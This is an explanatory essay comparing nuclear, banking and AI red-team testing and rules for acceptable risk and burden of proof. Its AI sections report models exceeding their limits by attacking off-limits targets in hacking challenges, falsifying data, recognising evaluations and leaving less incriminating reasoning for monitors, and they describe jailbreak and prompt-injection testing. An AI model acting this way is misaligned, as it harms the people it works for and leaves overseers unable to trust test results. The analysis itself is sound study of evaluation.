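People use the names of these tests loosely. Feffer and colleagues distinguish red teaming, which looks for weaknesses from a particular adversary's point of view, from penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a computer system. In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers assault a real site while its guards try to stop them. A stress test examines whether a system would withstand severe conditions, and needs no attackers. In banking, for example, a supervisor describes a severe recession and each bank calculates whether it would survive.

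| Test | Who sets the threat | What the attackers may do | What counts as success for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | The team, after studying a likely enemy | Anything within agreed limits | Often undefined, since the aim is a list of weaknesses |
| Penetration test | The owner, who names the systems to attack | Try to break into those systems | The testers fail to reach an agreed target |
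| Force-on-force exercise | A regulator, who describes the attacking group | Carry out a simulated assault | The guards stop the attackers in time |
| Stress test | A supervisor, who writes the scenario | There are no attackers | The bank still has enough capital |

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants must be able to defend against a design basis threat, which describes the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. Owners are not responsible for withstanding attacks that go beyond it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests each plant with mock attacks every three years.

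Inspectors spend a week touring the plant, studying the guards' strategy and trying out attacks on a mock-up. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. According to the NRC staff's description of the programme, the mock attackers have about two weeks to plan and rehearse. During the same two weeks, the owner can object to anything in the scenario that seems unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat. In the exercise, both sides use blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that simulates gunfire. A second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

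The attackers try to destroy a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool that holds used fuel. A fault tree would join the items in a target set with an AND gate, because all of them must fail to cause the damage. They are unlikely to all fail by chance, but that doesn't protect against attackers who go from one pump to the next and destroy both.

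The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025, the latest available. The agency carried out 17 inspections at power plants and one at a plant that processes nuclear fuel. It held 33 exercises in all and cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. The guards' defence was effective in 30 exercises and ineffective in two. In the remaining one, rated marginal, the attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them. Since 2018, the defence has been ineffective in zero to two exercises a year.

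Plants did much worse in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accepts that security has improved significantly since then. The two failure rates are not strictly comparable, because the NRC enlarged the assumed attacking force after 2001 and redesigned the exercises in 2004, but the later attackers were, if anything, harder to stop.

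The industry has long wanted to run the exercises itself. The NRC was about to agree when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular, and in 2005 Congress required by law that the NRC run them. In April 2026 the commissioners decided, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), that the agency will finish the current three-year cycle and then observe a single exercise that each plant conducts itself. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the staff had instead recommended a revised inspection with two exercises and a larger role for owners in writing the scenarios.

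The NRC staff list an independent attacking force, standard laser equipment, and NRC-written scenarios as protections against conflicts of interest in the agency's own exercises. None of these applies when the agency observes an exercise run by the plant. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared this new arrangement to professional wrestling. But the existing arrangement was less independent than it sounds, because the industry's trade association manages one of the two attacking forces and two plant operators manage the other, although NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both.

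The staff say the exercises still reveal weaknesses that nobody could easily find by reading a security plan. They also say they find fewer weaknesses than they used to, and plant employees know their own site better than any visitor, so there is a reasonable case for cutting back. The commissioners told the staff to respond promptly if performance declines, but a decline will be harder to notice if the people it would embarrass are running the test.

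### Attacks on live banking systems

European rules for banks and other financial firms keep the test secret from most of the defenders. The European Central Bank published a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required selected firms to undergo such tests since January 2025. Supervisors choose firms whose failure would cause widespread damage and normally require a test at least every three years.

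A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and proposes which critical services to include, and the supervisor approves the choice. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how. The testers then spend at least 12 weeks using its findings to attack the live systems that customers depend on. If they get stuck, the control team can help them past an obstacle so the rest of the test is not wasted. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the test together, and the firm must give its supervisor a plan for repairing the weaknesses.

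These tests are called penetration tests, but they are closer to red teaming because they start from a likely attacker. The threat differs for each firm and can change from one test to the next, unlike the design basis threat, which the NRC sets for the whole industry. This makes the tests more realistic but their results harder to compare. Each firm receives a certificate confirming only that it carried out the test properly, and the findings are confidential.

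Tests on live systems must also stop short of real damage. Testers may show that they could have stopped a bank's payments, but they must not stop them. For the same reason, the NRC's mock attackers can use simulated explosives to "destroy" a pump. In both cases, somebody has to judge what would have followed if the attack had been real.

### Red teams for AI models

AI developers adopted the term "red teaming" without agreeing on what it meant. In 2023 a US executive order described AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition left out who should do the testing, what resources they should have and what should happen to the findings. They examined six early exercises, five by AI companies and one at the DEF CON hacking conference. Some teams consisted of chosen experts, others of paid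 members of the public or conference visitors, and others of other language models. Only three exercises led to published examples of harmful output, though the team behind one of them released all 38,961 of its attacks.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming was useful, but that offering it as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". Their evidence covers only what companies had disclosed by early 2024. Developers now publish much more detail, and outside organisations often test models before release.

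Some of these tests examine whether a user can get harmful help from the model, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's training to refuse. Others examine prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make it act against the person it is working for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, based on 1,810 attacks. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, the attackers had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27 per cent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

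Other tests examine what the model does without any encouragement from an attacker. The British government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this fell to 2 of 500 runs, a rate that would still be worrying in a system responsible for security.

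In autumn 2026, an outside test led OpenAI to correct its next flagship model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing the model on dangerous biology tasks. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests on one benchmark, where previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

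With its normal safeguards on, the model refused every request throughout. One of its two layers of protection was almost completely missing, but testers who saw only the finished product would have found nothing wrong. The actual testers found the gap because OpenAI let them switch off the other layer. The retest used the same benchmark as the original test, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of dangerous requests.

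### What a result shows

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, at least under the conditions of the test, no matter how many earlier attacks failed. When an attack fails, it shows only that these particular attackers did not succeed with the time, access and rules they had.

| Test | Time | Help for the attackers | Do the defenders know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC mock attack | About four weeks, including planning | Inspectors study the site and choose weak points | Yes |
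| EU financial test | At least 12 weeks of attacks | The control team can help them past obstacles | Only the control team |
| SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days | Versions with safeguards removed | The developer does |

Even within the rules of the exercises, a small number of tests leaves the failure rate very uncertain. Two failures in 33 nuclear exercises is a rate of 6 per cent. If the exercises were independent trials of equally well-defended plants, the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n rule for a record with no failures. The chance of a successful attack next year also depends on whether anyone attacks. The NRC picks one target set for each exercise, while real attackers would look for the one easiest to reach.

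The number of attempts matters most when an attempt costs almost nothing. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88

Attempts are not really independent. Every attack may fail on some tasks, which would make the true figure lower, but attackers who learn from their failures would raise it. OpenAI accounts for this learning in its jailbreak tests by using automated attackers that adjust their strategy during a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

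Defenders who always train against the same opponent can also end up good at beating only that one. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. To test whether the models could also resist other attackers, the company took half the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used in training. A nuclear plant whose guards always practise against the same mock attackers has the same reason to bring in new ones.

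The National Research Council committee called red teaming a relatively cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents, but wrote that it only reveals vulnerabilities and does not directly help anyone choose between different kinds of defence. That choice also depends on how much damage each kind of attack could do. Suppose a red team gets through a site's gate in nine attempts out of ten and into its computer network in three out of ten. If an intruder at the gate could do £10,000 of damage and one in the network £1 million, a perfect gate would save £9,000 per attempted attack, while a software repair that only cut the network figure to two in ten would save £100,000.

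The red team in this example measured how often each attack works. Someone else has to estimate the damage and the cost of each repair, and use the models in the previous section to work out where the attackers would go next. The team can also attack again after the repair to test the "two in ten" figure, which is otherwise a guess.

### Narrow scope and advance notice

A test with too narrow a scope can miss serious threats. According to Lyman, people responsible for nuclear security before 2001 worried mainly about vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults. The NRC has never required plants to defend against attacks by aircraft or drones, so a plant with a perfect record in the exercises may have no defence against either. The September 2001 hijackers considered hitting a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they wrongly thought the airspace above it was protected.

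Anyone who judged a nuclear power plant's security by its mock attacks alone would also miss cybersecurity, the area where inspectors find the most to correct. Of the 61 security findings the NRC made at nuclear power plants in 2025, 41 came from cybersecurity inspections and five from mock attacks. These counts don't measure how serious the problems were, and almost all the findings were minor.

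Testers can narrow the scope of a test without meaning to. Feffer and colleagues found that people with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful output was easy to get. Harder subjects might then go untested, while a long list of successful attacks could make the testing look thorough. A company can reduce this problem by assigning subjects in advance or by paying more for a new kind of weakness than for another example of an old one.

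Advance notice makes defenders look better prepared than they are, but it can make a failure more informative. The plants that failed in the 1990s knew the tests were coming and prepared for them, so they would probably have done no better against a surprise attack. A plant that passes after the same preparation has shown what its guards can do at their best. An exercise with mock gunfire at a working reactor is hard to run without warning, because a guard who mistook it for a real attack might use live ammunition. Testers can attack a bank through its computers without that danger, so the European tests can be secret.

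### Overruled outcomes

The best-known dispute about an exercise concerns Millennium Challenge, a war game the American military held in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with manoeuvres by real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, which represented a hostile country in the Persian Gulf. He struck first and sank more than a dozen American warships in the simulation.

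The controllers restored the ships and continued. They then restricted the red side, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The blue side won, and the organisers presented the game as support for the new methods of warfare they had set out to test.

Restarting the exercise made sense because thousands of troops were available for only a few weeks, and stopping after the first battle would have left most of the planned experiments undone. A restart can also be informative, since the first defeat stays on the record and the second round may reveal something else. But once the controllers had restricted what the red side could do, the blue side's victory was no longer evidence that its methods would work against an enemy free to choose its own tactics.

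The NRC can classify an exercise as "indeterminate" when something unusual has distorted the result, but it classified none of the 2025 exercises this way. The category covers wins as well as unfair losses. If the guards win by using a method that was not part of their strategy or training, the NRC can decline to count the exercise as a success. The owner's right to challenge a scenario in advance is harder to assess from the published results, because they would not show an attack that the owner had persuaded the inspectors to drop.

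### Findings and their consequences

The NRC classed every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of "very low" security significance. NRC staff define an exercise as ineffective if the attackers destroy or disable the entire selected target set, which in a real attack would probably damage the core or the used fuel. The owner still has to correct the weakness, with temporary measures in the meantime if necessary, but the NRC then takes no further action on a finding in this category. This may be reasonable for a single mistake in an otherwise well-run exercise, but it also means that a plant gets no extra supervision after an ineffective exercise.

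From now on, the NRC will describe exercise outcomes as opportunities to learn and to correct weaknesses. The research that Feffer and colleagues surveyed supports this approach, as it includes a warning against treating a red-team exercise as an audit. People who expect a bad mark have a reason to hide what they know. A regulator that wants frank discussion might therefore hold one exercise for learning and a separate one for grading. Under the new plan, however, only the plant's own exercise would remain, and the NRC would have no independent test to compare it with.

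AI companies have more freedom to decide what to do about a finding. SecureBio could report the missing layer of protection in GPT-6.2 Astra, but it was up to OpenAI to repair it. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model four days later. That was enough time because SecureBio had sent preliminary findings two weeks earlier. A serious problem that first appeared in the final report would have put much more pressure on the release date.

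### When the model recognises the test

Guards are told when a mock attack is coming, but an AI model may be able to work out from the test itself that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had three days to examine a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51 per cent at the maximum. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

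A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of them. If testers observe misbehaviour at rate m, the rate when the model does not suspect a test is

m / (1 − r)

With the observed rate of 17 in 10,000 from Apollo's task and r at one half, this gives 0.34 per cent, only double the observed rate. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning gives only a rough idea of r. If r were really 99 per cent, the same observation would imply a rate of 17 per cent, and if r were 100 per cent, the tests would provide no information. The written reasoning also does not show whether recognising the test changed what the model did.

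*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that equal scores are a bad sign because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

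The same doubt applies to some of OpenAI's most impressive results. The company planted forbidden targets next to extremely hard hacking problems to see whether models would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden targets 55 per cent of the time at its maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions this evidence and raises the possibility that Astra is only pretending to be aligned. OpenAI also warns that a score of zero on this test does not establish that the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

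A model that recognises a simulation can also look more dangerous than it is. In the British institute's hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacked forbidden targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. This possibility did not reassure the institute, because models from other companies had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

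A test that looks like ordinary work should be harder for a model to recognise than an invented scenario. OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company judged misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and it found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

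## How much risk is acceptable, and who has to prove safety

When the analysts and red teams have finished, somebody has to decide whether the activity may go ahead. That person needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable and a burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. Some of the evidence about an extreme risk is nearly always missing.

### Four rules applied to one factory

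Suppose a factory has a 2 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people. A new shut-off system would cost $10 million and halve that chance for the factory's remaining 40 years. On average it would save 0.01 lives a year, or 0.4 over the 40 years. Whether the owner has to install it depends on which rule applies.

| Rule | Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year | No need to install it, because the factory is already below the line | An estimate of the total risk |
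| Cost-benefit analysis | Do not install it, because it costs more than it is worth | The risk with and without the system, and a money value for every kind of harm |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Probably install it, because the cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit | What each possible safety measure would cost and how much it would help |
| Strict precaution | Close the factory until the owner rules out an explosion | A credible account of the harm, then proof from the owner that it will not happen |

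The cost-benefit answer uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's value of $10.7 million, in 2022 dollars, for each death averted (EPA, 2024). The system is therefore worth about $4.3 million. That figure for each death averted has a standard deviation of $7.2 million, but even a value one standard deviation higher would raise the system's benefit to only $7.2 million.

### The American nuclear safety goals

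American law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear accidents, but Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how the agency adopted safety goals in 1986, after the Three Mile Island accident increased pressure for a clearer answer. One goal is that individuals should bear no significant additional risk from a plant. The other is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

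The commissioners attached numbers to these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The NRC has traditionally put that other risk at 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit is

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000

or 1 in 2 million a year. A similar objective limits the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles to 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. With a cancer risk of 2 in 1,000 a year, that comes to 2 in a million.

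A safety limit defined by comparison with other risks changes when those risks change. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, notes that the accidental death rate used to set the reactor limit dates from the mid-1970s, when road deaths made up about half of it. By 2022 the rate had reached 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Updating the calculation would allow reactors to be more dangerous because more people were dying from drugs. White doubts that overdoses belong in the figure, since the general population is not exposed to that risk.

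To check a plant against these objectives, an analyst has to estimate how an accident would affect the health of people living nearby. The NRC therefore uses simpler stand-ins. The best known is a core damage frequency, calculated from event and fault trees, of less than 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, pairs this with the cancer objective, though people often treat it as a stand-in for the safety goals in general. A separate limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, for large releases before people can evacuate, stands in for the prompt-death objective.

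White reproduces the NRC staff's derivation. In the worst release they considered, a person living nearby would have a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. If the containment failed every time the core was damaged, the highest acceptable frequency of core damage would be

(2/1,000,000) ÷ (4/1,000) = 5/10,000

The staff rounded this down to 1 in 10,000. For the prompt-death objective, they divided 5 in 10 million by a 3 per cent chance of death, got about 1 in 60,000, and rounded down to 1 in 100,000.

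These assumptions are cautious. The release used in the cancer calculation accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the cancer risk at the plant the staff used, Surry in Virginia. But every figure came from that one plant, so the stand-ins may not suit a different design. The target also predates the derivation. The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1980, and an industry group proposed the same number in 1981, reasoning that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades. For a fleet of 400 reactors, the target allows one case of core damage every 25 years.

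The American target is a goal that helps officials write detailed rules, which is much weaker than a number that each developer must prove it has met. Writers on AI often wrongly cite it as a legal requirement, as in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) and *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan). In 1990 the NRC's commissioners called the figure a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations, but told staff not to impose it, because the uncertainties in risk assessment were too great for a licensing standard. The staff later tried to make the health objectives binding in Part 53, the new rules for advanced reactors, and the commissioners refused again. Applicants now propose their own risk measures and targets, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

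The goals also fit extreme risks poorly because they limit the risk to each individual without considering how many people would die together. A technology with a 1 in 2 million chance per year of killing everyone on Earth would just meet the prompt-death limit. With eight billion people alive, it would cause an average of 4,000 deaths a year. The advisory committee had wanted to give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The final goals left out both this weighting and contaminated land. The 1983 version also explicitly excluded sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring the risk.

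A proposed limit of 1 in a million per year on the chance of a large release might have filled part of the gap. NRC staff spent several years trying to define a large release. They found that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and in 1993 the commissioners let them stop.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British nuclear regulators rely less on fixed numbers. Under the principle known as ALARP, an owner must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. If C is the cost of a measure, B the value of the harm it would prevent and k the factor that counts as gross, the owner may refuse only when

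C > k × B

For the factory's shut-off system, C is about 2.3 times B, so the owner would have to install it if k were 3. The law sets no single value for k, and Behrens and Özcan point out that the regulator has to judge each site individually.

ALARP is useful when nobody knows the total risk. An engineer may be unable to say how often a plant will explode but still know that a second valve is cheap and would prevent many possible explosions. The rule works less well when the remaining harm is enormous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that if an AI system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they suggest ALARP as a way to deal with this problem. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the owner would have to take every possible measure, including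 cancelling the project. To avoid this result, somebody must first put a finite value on the catastrophe.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove a similar principle, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the proposal keeps the current scientific model of radiation risk, which a presidential order had criticised. The NRC would adopt what it calls a "graded approach to dose management". Its chair, Ho Nieh, told reporters that this would make the rules clearer without lowering the standard of safety (Washington Examiner, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*). The final rule is due in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank. Fixed limits are easier to follow, but they give an owner no reason to reduce a dose that is already below the limit,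 even when doing so would be cheap.

### Cost-benefit analysis and precaution

The NRC requires plants to provide adequate protection regardless of cost. To require an existing plant to make an improvement beyond that, the agency must show that it would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the expense. The advisory committee warned in 1986 that cost-benefit calculations could become the main factor in safety decisions, when they should be only one part of the judgement.

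Cost-benefit analysis requires more evidence than the other rules because it needs a probability and a price for every important outcome. The EPA's figure values a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of death at $10.70 per person. A precaution that reduced everyone's risk by that much would be worth about $3.6 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. But the EPA's figure is meant for small changes in individual risk, and it doesn't measure what people would pay to prevent the deaths of everyone they know. Where losses follow a power law with no finite average, as Sornette and colleagues found for nuclear accidents, the result also depends heavily on the largest accident the analyst chooses to include.

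The precautionary principle requires much less knowledge of probabilities. In the mild version, which governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the strict version, an activity may not begin until its promoter shows that it is safe. Both versions need a test for which fears to take seriously. The German constitutional court, for example, required a coherent account of how the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth.

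The strict version is hard to apply when refusing a technology also carries a serious risk. For example, banning the use of sulphate aerosols to cool the planet could be more dangerous than allowing it if the climate were heading for catastrophe without them.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable and companies must demonstrate that their products are safe enough. Wasil and colleagues want the same arrangement for advanced AI. For example, a regulator might limit the probability of a disaster involving AI-enabled biological weapons to 1 in 100,000, and a developer would have to show that its activities kept the risk below that.

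The limit has no stated time period or rule for sharing it among developers, which greatly affects the total risk it would allow. If ten developers each released ten models a year, and each model carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

The general argument for putting the burden on developers has three premises:

1. The harm cannot be undone.
2. The developer holds the evidence and gains from going ahead.
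3. The developer can produce the evidence at a bearable cost.

If the harm cannot be undone, wrongly approving a technology is worse than wrongly refusing it, because a regulator can reverse a refusal later. But a refusal can also cause irreversible harm if people die waiting for a useful technology. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. The committee proposed a goal of fewer than 2 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity. On those figures, each year's delay to a large reactor that met the goal would have caused somewhere between 8 and 200 additional deaths if coal supplied the electricity instead.

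The same comparison can favour delay when the possible harm is much larger. Suppose a technology would save 100,000 lives a year but might cause human extinction. A year of further safety work is worth the wait if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1/80,000

counting only people alive today. The year has to be one in which somebody learns something or makes the technology safer. A delay that changes nothing costs 100,000 lives and leaves the risk where it was. Some delays are of this kind. White cites a Congressional Budget Office report that blamed changing regulatory requirements for much of the delay in building American reactors in the 1970s. A heavy burden of proof does less damage if developers know in advance what they will have to prove.

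The premise that the developer holds the evidence and gains from approval is more secure. The developer knows how it built the system, can run tests on it, and makes money if it is approved. If regulators had to prove danger, the developer could win approval by not looking for it. Chauncey Starr of EPRI replied in 1981 that a nuclear company already has a strong interest in safety, because an accident would destroy an expensive plant. But he accepted that regulators must require the features that protect only the public, such as the containment building. The gap between the company's interest and the public's is larger for extreme risks, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however many people it harms.

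Intelligence agencies know more than a biotechnology or AI company does about who is trying to make a weapon, and they keep much of that knowledge secret. A regulator cannot fairly require a developer to estimate that threat unless the government shares what it knows. Otherwise, the government would have to make the estimate itself.

The premise most likely to fail is that developers can produce the evidence. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000 per trial from a clean record alone, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless trials. When a limit is too low for anyone to verify, requiring proof amounts to a ban or encourages developers to present guesses as measurements. Supporters of the requirement can answer that nobody should release a technology if nobody can show that it will not cause a global catastrophe. This position is consistent, but it is an argument for a ban, and its supporters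 need to defend it as one and account for the benefits that would be lost.

In 1980, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core melts happened much less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. They therefore wanted separate limits on core melts and on the chance that a melt leads to a large release. By 1987 they were recommending a limit of 1 in 10 on that chance. Combined with a limit of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, this would limit large releases to one per 100,000 reactor-years. Each limit is easier to check than the combined frequency, but multiplying them would understate the risk if an earthquake could both melt the core and break the containment.

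Requiring developers to prove safety makes most sense when a mistake would be permanent, people can do without the technology for a while, and developers can gather evidence in small, safe steps. The further a case is from these conditions, the more a regulator needs to know about what people would lose if it refused approval.

### Big bang, low bar

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives a reason for treating the two sides of such a dispute differently: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to set up Cambridge's research on existential risk, wanted a slogan for this principle as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called on people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already causing.

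Some institutions already apply this principle. Emergency departments admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending a heart attack patient home could be fatal. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each case, the side whose mistake would be more serious has to prove more. Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss a warning of extinction needs a very strong case, including a realistic estimate of the chance that they are wrong.

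Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, had warned managers six months earlier that the rubber seals could fail. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled them after a NASA official on the call asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential inquiry that they in effect had to prove the launch was unsafe.

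NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th mission. The 24 earlier successes could rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above about 1 in 8, so they did not support the managers' figure. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.025 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, two had been lost in 135 flights.

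Price uses commercial aviation to suggest a limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, which he offers as a very crude upper bound. This bound is hard to apply because a new technology has no obvious equivalent of a flight.

The argument also moves from how likely a danger must be before people take it seriously to how much danger they should accept, and these need different thresholds. If a response costs C and would certainly prevent damage D, it is worthwhile when the probability of the damage is greater than C/D. To prevent a $1 trillion loss, a $1 million study is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in a million, but giving up a $10 billion technology is worthwhile only above 1 in 100. Price's principle is therefore very persuasive against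 an editorial that dismisses a danger, but much less persuasive as a reason to stop work on the technology.

### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a million people by magic if you refuse. You don't believe it, so the stranger keeps raising the number of deaths until that number, multiplied by the tiny probability you assign to the threat being real, outweighs the loss of your wallet.

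Price accepts this as a reasonable objection to his principle, and replies that any practical answer has to depend on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection has little to do with AI, because leading scientists put the probability of an AI disaster far above tiny. Wasil and colleagues, for example, cite a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is about 10 to 25 per cent.

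People who think these estimates are badly wrong can still reject them, but they have to dispute the evidence, because the complaint about tiny probabilities no longer applies. The reply is less useful for other technologies. It gives no threshold below which people may ignore a probability, and experts can disagree about who the experts are.

There is also a mathematical answer. If p(N) is the chance that a threat to kill N people is real, the expected number of deaths is p(N) × N. Raising N helps the mugger only if p(N) falls more slowly than N rises. A sensible listener might find a trillion deaths by magic more than a million times less believable than a million deaths, so the bigger threat would mean fewer expected deaths. But p(N) needs a reason to fall that fast. It has one in the case of magic, because nothing connects the stranger's words to the deaths. When scientists can describe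 how a failure would spread, a larger disaster may be only slightly less likely than a smaller one.

### Safety cases

A developer who has to prove safety can do so with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues note, and the oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform restarted a pump without knowing that others had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The leaking gas exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory.

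Before then, safety in such industries had largely meant following detailed design rules. An operator could obey all of them without considering how the platform as a whole might kill its crew. With a safety case, the operator chooses the methods but has to explain why they are enough.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches what each might contain for a general-purpose AI model.

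| Part | What it must establish | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Arguments | Why the system meets the objectives | The model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tried |
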